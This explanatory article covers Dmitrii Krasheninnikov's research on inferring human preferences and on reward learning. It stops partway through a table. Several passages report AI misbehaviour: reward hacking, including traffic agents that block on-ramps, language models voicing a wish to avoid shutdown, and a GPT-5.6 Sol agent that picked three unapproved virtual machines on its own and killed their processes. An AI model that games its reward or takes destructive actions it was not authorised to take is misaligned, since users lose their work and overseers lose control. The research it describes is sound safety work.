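# Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's research on inferring human preferences and on how language models learn from their training data

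## Who is Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, and what problem does his work address?

Dmitrii Krasheninnikov is a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In his early papers, he studied how a machine can work out what people want when nobody has written it down in full. His later papers are about what language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from their training text.

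Krasheninnikov took a master's degree in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam. On his student homepage, he wrote that he was interested in how an AI can "robustly infer what humans want from what they do". During and after the degree he worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and he spent a year at Sony AI in Zurich working on robotics and reinforcement learning. He then began a PhD at the University of Cambridge with David Krueger and Richard Turner, and in January 2026 his homepage still described him as a PhD student there. Krueger has since left Cambridge. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* lists him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. CIFAR's page *David Krueger* dates his Canadian research chair to 2025.

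Krasheninnikov thinks it plausible that people will build AI systems within the next decade that can do everything humans can do using computers. He assumes such systems will spread widely, and fears that humanity could then permanently lose control over its future. He presents his research as an attempt to prevent that. He gives no probability for either the development of such systems or the loss of control. Besides the papers on preferences and training data, he has co-authored work on capability elicitation (bringing out a model's full abilities) and on activation probes, which read information from a model's internal activity.

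### Rewards, policies and language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the surroundings change to a new state. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. Training changes the policy so that the total reward rises. Researchers usually count later rewards a little less than earlier ones, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so that the value of a policy $\pi$ is the expected sum

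$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The designer supplies the reward function and leaves it to the agent to discover how to earn the reward.

Designers often define the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state such as the number of broken vases or the distance to a destination. If the designer forgets the vases, their weight is zero, and an agent whose shortest path runs through a vase has no reason to walk around it. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that the agent causes while pursuing its goal but that the task description did not mention.

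A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. Some fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. If the reward function differs from what people want, a chatbot can therefore learn behavior they don't want, just as a robot can.

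### Reward hacking

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that learned to maximise its score left the course and circled endlessly to collect bonus items. The programmers wanted the agent to finish the race, and the score was a proxy, or stand-in, for that goal. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the phenomenon its first formal definition. Krasheninnikov is the third of the four authors. The authors call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

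$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and an agent can increase the proxy reward in any way without lowering the true reward. The definition does not assume that training ends at the best policy for the proxy, because training with neural networks often ends at a different policy and can suddenly produce new behaviour.

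An example with a two-room house shows how much depends on the set of policies. The true reward is one point for each clean room, A or B. The proxy counts only room A.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neither room | 0 | 0 |
| Clean A only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean B only | 0 | 1 |
| Clean both rooms | 1 | 2 |
| Clean B always, A 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first four policies are deterministic, meaning they leave nothing to chance. Switching between them never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The worst case is a switch from "B only" to "A only", which raises the proxy and leaves the true reward unchanged. The last policy involves chance, and including it makes a harmful switch possible. If the robot switches from this policy to "A only", its proxy score rises from 0.9 to 1 while its true reward drops from 1.9 to 1.

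The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It covers the set of all policies that may choose their actions at random, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, then either one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that is simpler than the true reward in any interesting way is therefore hackable.

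The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Random policies fill a solid region in the space of possible counts, so from a point inside the region one can take a small step in any direction. Unless the two rewards increase in the same direction, some step raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. In the two-room house, one such step is to clean A slightly more often and B much less often. The theorem still holds if one keeps only the policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because each of these sets still contains a solid region.

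Skalse and colleagues prove a different result for finite sets of policies. If at least two policies in the set differ in their visit counts, then for every reward function there is another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the original reward function towards one that reverses the order of two policies. The two policies must tie before their order flips, and a reward function that turns a preference into a tie is still unhackable with respect to the original.

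However, knowing that such a proxy exists doesn't help a designer much in finding one. In a three-room example from the same paper, the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is 1, 1.5 and 2, and a proxy that gives one point per room is safe for a robot with a deterministic policy. If the true reward for the kitchen is 3 instead, the same proxy becomes hackable, because it gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). A designer who knew the true rewards well enough to tell these cases apart would have little need for the proxy.

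The theorem matters for attempts to learn a reward from human behaviour, including Krasheninnikov's own. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. Krasheninnikov's other early papers are about getting a better reward. The algorithm RLSP learns a reward from the observed state of the world, the method MIRD derives one from two conflicting rewards, and in assistance the machine keeps learning about the person's reward while it acts.

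### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A single pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite ways makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy and even if the loss is tiny. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a very high true reward, although, in their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. A later work, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), adds that one cannot infer from hackability alone whether the resulting policy does good or harm, let alone catastrophic harm.

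Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take this objection further and offer a replacement. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, which they call the base policy. They require a positive correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

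The two definitions can classify the same proxy differently. Suppose the base policy cleans room A half the time and never cleans B. It scores 0.5 on both rewards, and every policy that maximises the proxy always cleans A and so earns a true reward of at least 1. By the correlation-based definition, this proxy is not hackable. If the base policy instead always cleans B and cleans A 90% of the time, the proxy is hackable again, because cleaning only A maximises the proxy but earns a true reward of 1, compared with 1.9 for the base policy. The result under this definition depends on what the machine would have done otherwise. That matches how engineers judge a system, but it also means that a proxy can more easily count as unhackable when the base policy is poor.

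What the new definition buys is a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy $\pi$ that stays within the states and actions the base policy can reach,

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ is the true reward that $\pi$ gains over the base policy, and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is its gain on the proxy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the states and actions that $\pi$ visits have moved from those that the base policy visits. The gain in true reward is sure to be positive when the gain on the proxy is larger than the penalty for moving away from the base policy, and this penalty shrinks as the correlation grows. A designer needs an estimate of $r$ to evaluate the bound, which requires at least some access to the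 true reward.

They tested the idea in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. Agents that optimised only speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In thousands, the median true reward fell from −2.28 for the base policy to −57.38. With the $\chi^2$ penalty it rose to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of an agent trained on the true reward. The result was more modest in a pandemic simulator, where the best penalty of any kind improved the true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, compared with −2.65 for an agent trained on the true reward. Staying close to known behaviour prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic simulator it also gave up most of the possible gain.

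### Two broader papers from the same circle

Krasheninnikov also took part in a wider argument about what happens when systems of this kind leave the laboratory. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and tie it to four characteristics:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
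- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or look far ahead.

They illustrate this with a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the user can no longer decide which papers are relevant.

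The authors expect harms that build up slowly across a society, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise housing costs across the United States. They also expect people to lose collective control, either because institutions hand decisions to machines one by one or because power becomes concentrated among the few people who build them. They identify reward hacking as a possible source of harms that nobody has yet identified, and say it could do the most damage in finance, health care and law.

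Chan and colleagues argue that when software is called an agent, people, including its makers, remain responsible for it, much as an employer can be liable for harm that an employee causes. They use the word "agent" to oppose the view that developers fully control what a machine learning system does. Their evidence is weaker on whether such systems will seek power. It comes from experiments in which language models produced text expressing a wish for wealth or to avoid being shut off, and the authors warn that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it. The paper lists 11 of its 22 authors, including Krasheninnikov, as major contributors to the writing. It is not known which parts are his.

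His connection to the other paper is slighter. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues thank him for feedback on a draft of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). He is not an author, though Krueger is. The paper is a research agenda of about a hundred pages, excluding references. It sets out 18 challenges: seven concern the scientific understanding of language models, six the methods for developing and deploying them, and five their place in society, including whose values they should carry and how governments should regulate them. It draws more than 200 research questions from these challenges, each roughly the size of a doctoral thesis. The authors call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm, so an aligned system can still be unsafe. They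 leave out AI systems other than language models and risks they regard as speculative.

Several of the questions are closely related to Krasheninnikov's later work. Anwar and colleagues ask how fine-tuning changes a pretrained model. They also ask whether an attacker could plant harmful behaviour through training documents, with the model later combining their content and acting on it even though no prompt repeats it. The second question depends on how much of its training text a model treats as true. His papers on implicit meta-learning and on training order report experiments on this.

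## What can a machine infer about people's preferences from the state of the world?

Anyone who writes a reward function has to specify what the machine should achieve and everything it should leave alone. People forget most of what it should leave alone because their surroundings already suit them in those respects. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes inferring these missing preferences from the state of the environment. People have been acting in a home before a robot arrives, so the state of the home already reflects what they want. Rohin Shah and Krasheninnikov are equal first authors.

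Their main example is again a vase that Alice forgets to mention. She asks the robot to go to the purple door, and the fragile vase is on the shortest route. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains this in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, so Alice would do it under only a few of the reward functions she might have. A vase gathers dust under almost all of them, so the robot can infer very little from a dusty vase.

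### A noisily rational Alice

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it. The usual input is a set of demonstrations, which record the states a person passed through and the actions they took. The method also needs a model of how people choose, and the model has to allow for mistakes. Shah and colleagues use a common one, in which Alice is noisily rational (the technical term is Boltzmann-rational). In state $s$ she takes action $a$ with probability

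$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is roughly the total reward she can expect from then on if she takes that action. She chooses almost at random between actions of similar value, and rarely picks one that is much worse than the best.

A small example with invented numbers shows how an intact vase becomes evidence. Suppose two equally long routes cross the room and one of them runs through the vase. An indifferent Alice takes either route with equal probability, so she leaves the vase intact on half her trips. A careful Alice, for whom a broken vase costs 3.9 units of reward, leaves it intact on 98% of them. The robot starts with even odds between the two. After one trip with the vase intact, Bayes' rule gives

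$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.5} \approx 66\%.$$

After three trips the probability is $0.98^3/(0.98^3 + 0.5^3)$, or about 88%. If the vase stands where no sensible route passes, both Alices leave it intact every time, and the odds stay even no matter how many trips Alice makes.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

The robot has no demonstrations and sees only $s_0$, the state of the room when it arrives. It assumes that Alice acted for $T$ steps before then. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the algorithm that Shah and colleagues derive, looks for the reward function that makes $s_0$ most probable.

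The reward is linear: $r(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists the features of the state and $\theta$ their weights. For any choice of weights, the model of Alice gives the probability of each possible past $\tau$, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions. The probability of the observed state is the sum over all pasts that end in it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

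RLSP improves the weights by gradient ascent, changing them repeatedly in the direction that raises $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ fastest. That direction is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The last factor is what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would compute if $\tau$ were a demonstration. RLSP computes it for every past that could have led to $s_0$ and weights each by its probability, given $s_0$ and the current $\theta$. For a single past,

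$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( f(s_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s'_{t+1})\big] - \mathcal{F}_t(s_t) \Big).$$

$\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ is the expected feature count, the total of each feature that Alice would accumulate from state $s$ at time $t$ until the robot arrives, if she acted on the current weights. The expectation is over the states that her actual action could have produced. Each term of the sum compares the features expected after her choice with those expected before it, so the weights move towards the features her choices brought about.

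In the two-route example with one trip, an Alice who puts zero weight on broken vases breaks the vase half the time. No past that ends with an intact vase contains a broken one. The difference in the average number of broken vases is −0.5, so RLSP lowers the weight on them. When the weight reaches −3.9, the difference has shrunk to −0.02. It never reaches zero, so the weight would keep falling slowly forever. A prior centred on zero stops this by treating large weights as unlikely.

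The number of possible pasts grows exponentially with $T$, but RLSP doesn't have to list them. It uses dynamic programming, which keeps running totals for each state and updates them one time step at a time. This works only if the program can list all the states.

Shah and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the whole distribution over reward functions instead of the single best one. It was slower and noisier, so they did not pursue it. That version could have shown which features the robot was still uncertain about, and the robot could then have asked Alice about them.

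The robot finally acts on a sum of two rewards,

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that Alice stated and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The authors describe the sum as a simple heuristic, and Krasheninnikov's later work on MIRD looks for a better way to combine conflicting rewards.

### Five test environments

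Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, small maps divided into squares. In most of them, the stated reward leaves out something Alice cares about. They compared RLSP with three other methods. The simplest follows only the stated reward, and another subtracts a penalty for any change in the features from their values in $s_0$.

The third is relative reachability, a penalty developed at DeepMind by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It measures how many options the agent has closed off. Let $R(x; y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, let $s_t$ be the current state, and let $s'_t$ be the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is proportional to

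$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big( R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0 \big),$$

the average loss of reachability over all states $\mathcal{S}$. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so it costs a lot. The method needs no hand-coded features and no information about Alice, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish irreversible changes that she wants from those she doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by weighing the penalty against the task reward, so that an agent told to make an omelette will still break the eggs.

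| Environment | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
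| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the vase room, RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight. It also gives carpets a small positive weight, but only because Alice's likely routes cross them.

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoids all change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because Alice's preferences don't help explain where the train is.

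In the apple environment, the stated reward is zero. The basket was empty when Alice began and holds two apples when the robot arrives, so RLSP infers that apples belong in baskets. The robot then picks more apples, whereas a robot using either of the two penalty methods leaves them on the trees.

The battery environment contains a train that stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries and one is left. RLSP infers both that she wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, because the observed state provides little evidence to distinguish the two preferences. Both preferences lead the robot to deliver the remaining battery. The stated reward covers the train in the easy version, but only reaching the purple door in the hard version. Both penalty methods fail in the hard version because they treat using up a battery as damage.

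In the last room, the vase is on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would take. RLSP gives broken vases a weight close to zero and the robot walks through the vase, as the calculation with even odds would predict. Both penalties protect this vase because they don't depend on where Alice has walked.

These environments were designed to display RLSP's properties, so the number of successes in the table is weak evidence of how often the method would work elsewhere. The table is better evidence of which kinds of cases each method can distinguish. The battery result is the most informative because it shows a penalty on change or on lost options blocking a side effect that people want.

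### Wrong beliefs about the past

In those tests the robot knew the state from which Alice had started. Shah and colleagues repeated them with a uniform prior, under which she might have started in any state. Most of the inferred weights became smaller, because many of the added pasts gave Alice no opportunity to break anything. The robot no longer inferred a spurious liking for carpets, and it no longer failed on the far-away vase. If Alice might have started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase is evidence about her preferences. The robot does better here with less information, because it no longer fits its conclusions to the few pasts that begin at Alice's true starting point. But a vase that isn't on a sensible route from any starting point would still give no evidence.

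The robot must also assume a value for $T$, the length of time that Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, almost any goal could explain one or two actions, and the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what not to do, since a vase that has survived a hundred steps is stronger evidence than one that has survived ten. But it draws worse conclusions about tasks. For example, if it assumes that Alice took 100 steps to pick only two apples, it will infer that she doesn't care much about apples. In these experiments, a wrong $T$ never made the robot do worse than it would have done on the stated reward alone. The paper warns that this may be specific to gridworlds, because real people follow long plans and the robot may see only part of one. A robot delivered halfway through a kitchen renovation could conclude that Alice wanted bare walls.

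### Objections, and the authors' replies

RLSP requires a model of the environment's dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state and what changes by itself. If the model left out that dust settles by itself, a robot could infer from a dusty vase that Alice likes dust. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the dynamics can't be learned from a single state. They suggest that the robot learn a model of its environment while acting, and update its estimate of Alice's preferences as the model improves.

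The method depends just as much on hand-coded features. By naming broken vases as a feature, the designer has already told the robot that they might matter. Without a list of features, a reward function that gives one point for the exact observed state and nothing for any other would explain the evidence very well but be useless. The authors also call the assumption of hand-coded features unrealistic, and expect later methods to relax it.

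The inferred reward also favours leaving things as they are, which Shah calls a "status quo bias" in his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. If Alice's room is messy because she has had no time to tidy it, RLSP will not infer that she wants it clean. Shah concludes that observing the state is best suited to learning what the robot should not change, and he treats the inferred reward as a starting belief for the robot to update as it interacts with the person. RLSP has no way to ask Alice what she wants, but Shah and Krasheninnikov say that ideally the robot would notice when the inferred and stated rewards conflict, and ask her.

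RLSP can miss preferences for conditions that people did not bring about. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" describes this limitation as mostly irrelevant to household robots but possibly important for more capable systems. I think the atmosphere is like the far-away vase, because its survival is not evidence that anyone cares about it.

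In the apple example, nobody asked the robot to harvest anything, and a robot that acts on inferred tasks may do one of them instead of the job Alice gave it. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear whether this ability is desirable. They propose splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing and the conditions she wanted to preserve, so that the robot could adopt only the conditions. People in the same household pursue different tasks but mostly agree that vases should stay whole, so a method that modelled several people might be able to separate tasks from conditions, though the paper doesn't develop one.

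### Dropping some of the assumptions

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the method to settings with too many states to list. Krasheninnikov is not among the authors. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, learns its features with a neural network that compresses states into a short list of numbers. It replaces the sum over all pasts with samples, in three steps:

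1. Starting from the observed state, it simulates backwards, using one learned model that guesses Alice's previous action and another that guesses the previous state.
2. From the point it reaches, it simulates forwards with a policy trained on the current reward.
3. It changes the weights in favour of features that are more common in the backward runs than in the forward ones.

If the current reward favours breaking the vase, the vase breaks in the forward runs but stays intact in the backward runs, which start from an intact vase. The method then lowers the reward's weight on broken vases. It still needs a simulator of the environment.

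Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP in simulation, on a pendulum to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. They trained a policy on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP only a single state from the policy's behaviour. They compared it with a simpler method that rewards similarity to the observed state and ignores the past, and with GAIL, an established imitation method, which also received the action and the next state. The table shows average true reward.

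| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity shortcut | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The shortcut beats Deep RLSP on four of the five tasks. The observed state includes the speeds of the joints, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows most of what running requires, and simulating the past adds little. The pendulum result is also uncertain. Its standard error over three runs is 299, almost as large as the average, which means one run earned nearly all the reward. The data used to learn the features for this task also included an expert balancing the pendulum.

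The better evidence for simulating the past comes from a cheetah balancing on its front leg. Deep RLSP reproduced this skill fairly well from one state, though the cheetah sometimes fell over, and the shortcut produced nothing like it. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match a jumping skill closely. The researchers judged both skills by watching videos because their numerical measure of similarity was inconclusive. The backward models were hard to train, and the researchers simulated at most ten steps into the past to keep errors from building up. Like RLSP, the method assumes that a single person produced the observed state, whereas many people with different aims shape most real surroundings.

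### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents now edit files, send emails and change calendars, and their users' instructions leave out as much as Alice's did. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects the two fields and notes that researchers have mostly studied language models' side effects when evaluating finished models rather than when training them.

One such evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 models 201 office tasks each. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, or 4.1% excluding tasks with ambiguous instructions. On the ambiguous tasks, the models acted in 38.8% of runs when they should have asked a question first.

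The benchmark defines permission with an explicit list for each task rather than inferring it from the state. In one case, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The benchmark counts the comment as a violation, but an agent that inferred preferences from the state could easily conclude that the user wants tickets kept up to date, much as RLSP infers that Alice wants more apples.

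A training method at OpenAI comes closer to the 2019 idea. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. The model learns to preserve a person's work, but the developers chose that rule in advance, so the model doesn't have to infer what the person cares about from the state of the world.

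Preserving edits in this way does not protect everything that people want left alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work may have been lost. The running processes were evidence that somebody was using those machines, just as the intact vase is evidence that somebody has been walking around it. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model's assumption that anything the user has not clearly prohibited is allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the successor model, Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in tests of browsing and office work.

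## What should a machine do when evidence about a person's wishes conflicts or is incomplete?

The robot that used RLSP added the reward it had inferred to the reward Alice had stated, which is risky if one of the two is wrong. Suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast, but in the past she has nearly always chosen cake. A program that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices will reach opposite conclusions with equal confidence. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and giving in at weak moments. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) start from this example in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. They argue that a machine that cannot tell which source is wrong should become less certain and continue to consider several possible rewards.

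### Why multiplying the evidence fails

The textbook way to combine two sources is Bayes' rule. If $\tilde\theta^1$ and $\tilde\theta^2$ are the reward weights that the two programs inferred, and $\theta$ stands for Alice's true weights, then

$$p(\theta \mid \tilde\theta^1, \tilde\theta^2) \propto p(\theta)\, p(\tilde\theta^1 \mid \theta)\, p(\tilde\theta^2 \mid \theta).$$

This is correct if the sources are independent given $\theta$ and both likelihoods come from accurate models of Alice. If either model is misspecified, the product can be meaningless. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses.

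| Alice... | Probability of her words | Probability of her choices | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 8% |
| prefers cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 8% |
| doesn't care | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 85% |

The robot ends up fairly sure that Alice doesn't care, which neither source suggested. This result depends on the two tiny probabilities, and a wrong model is least reliable about events to which it assigns very low probabilities. Better models of human bias would help, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can make them perfect, so they look for a method that works despite errors in the model.

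### Four requirements

What the combined distribution should look like depends on its use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have in mind an agent that must act now but can learn more about the reward later. It would be annoying if a household robot had to learn how we want our walls painted before it would bake a cake. Such an agent has to earn reward, gather information and preserve option value, meaning its ability to pursue whichever reward turns out to be the true one. They derive four requirements:

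1. The distribution should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one input or the other, because errors may affect each weight separately. For inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3), this adds (0, 0) and (3, 3).
2. It should include rewards that make intermediate trade-offs between features.
3. If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. The strong version applies this to each feature separately, so if both inputs make the robot wash dishes with soap, every reward in the distribution does.
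4. The behaviours that the two inputs lead to should be about equally common, so that neither drowns out the other.

Intermediate trade-offs between price and time matter when an assistant books a flight. Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest she prefers cheap flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table shows how the four available flights score under both sets of weights and two compromises between them.

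| Weights (price, hours) | $1, 9 h | $2, 5 h | $6, 2 h | $9, 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −9) | −82 | −47 | −24 | **−18** |
| (−3, −7) | −66 | −41 | **−32** | −34 |
| (−5, −5) | −50 | **−35** | −40 | −50 |
| (−9, −1) | **−18** | −23 | −56 | −82 |

Each flight is the best choice under one set of weights. Averaging the two inputs gives (−5, −5), and an assistant that adopts this average books the two-dollar flight when it should have asked Alice first.

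### How MIRD samples a reward

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes the behaviour that the two rewards lead to, rather than their weights. To draw one reward from its distribution, the method

1. picks a random proportion $b$ between 0 and 1
2. simulates a set of runs, each of which follows the first input reward with probability $b$ and the second otherwise
3. uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set, as if one noisily rational person had produced it.

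If seven of ten runs end with cake and three with toast, the inferred reward makes a noisily rational agent bake cake about 70% of the time. Repeating the procedure gives a distribution over rewards.

The third step finds a reward whose expected feature counts match those of the simulated runs. Writing $\mathcal{F}^\theta$ for the feature counts of an agent that pursues $\theta$, every sampled reward therefore satisfies

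$$\mathcal{F}^{\theta} = \alpha \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^1} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta^2}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the true return of any sampled reward lies between the returns of the two inputs. At worst, an agent that follows a sampled reward does as badly as one that follows the worse input. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound for such a method. The bound doesn't guarantee good performance if both inputs are bad. It also holds only in the environment where the runs took place, because two rewards that produce the same behaviour there may produce different behaviour in a new environment.

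The equation also shows that MIRD need not cover every intermediate trade-off. The best flights under the two input rewards are ($1, 9 h) and ($9, 1 h), where price and hours add up to 10. Any mixture of these flights also averages 10, but the middle flights add up to 7 and 8, so no sampled reward reliably leads the assistant to either middle flight. To produce an even mixture, a single linear reward must rank both extremes above the middle flights, which it can do only if its weights are positive, as if Alice enjoyed paying more and travelling longer. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but if Alice's true weights are (−5, −5), both extremes score −50 and the assistant misses a middle flight that scores −35.

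A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates runs from every combination of the two inputs' weights. For the flights, this adds (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), which both favour the two-dollar flight. MIRD-IF allows for separate errors in each weight and, according to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, for intermediate trade-offs. However, its worst case is that of the worst combination, which can be worse than either input.

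### Flour, dough and pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD, MIRD-IF and five simpler methods in a small kitchen gridworld. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps is reversible. In each state $s$ the robot picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0)\big].$$

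$Q$ is again the expected future reward, $Q_r$ is the same quantity under reward $r$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty is the average loss of future reward over the rewards in the distribution. It is adapted from an earlier method that penalised whole plans. Applying it to single actions instead lets the robot begin a recipe and pause before the step that would close off an option.

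In one test, the first input gave cake a weight of 3, the second gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. In another test, both inputs favoured cake. One of these inputs came from RLSP, which inferred a weight of about 0.1 from the presence of a cake in the kitchen.

| Method | Inputs disagree on cake or toast | Both inputs favour cake |
|---|---|---|
| Add the weights | makes cake or toast | makes cake |
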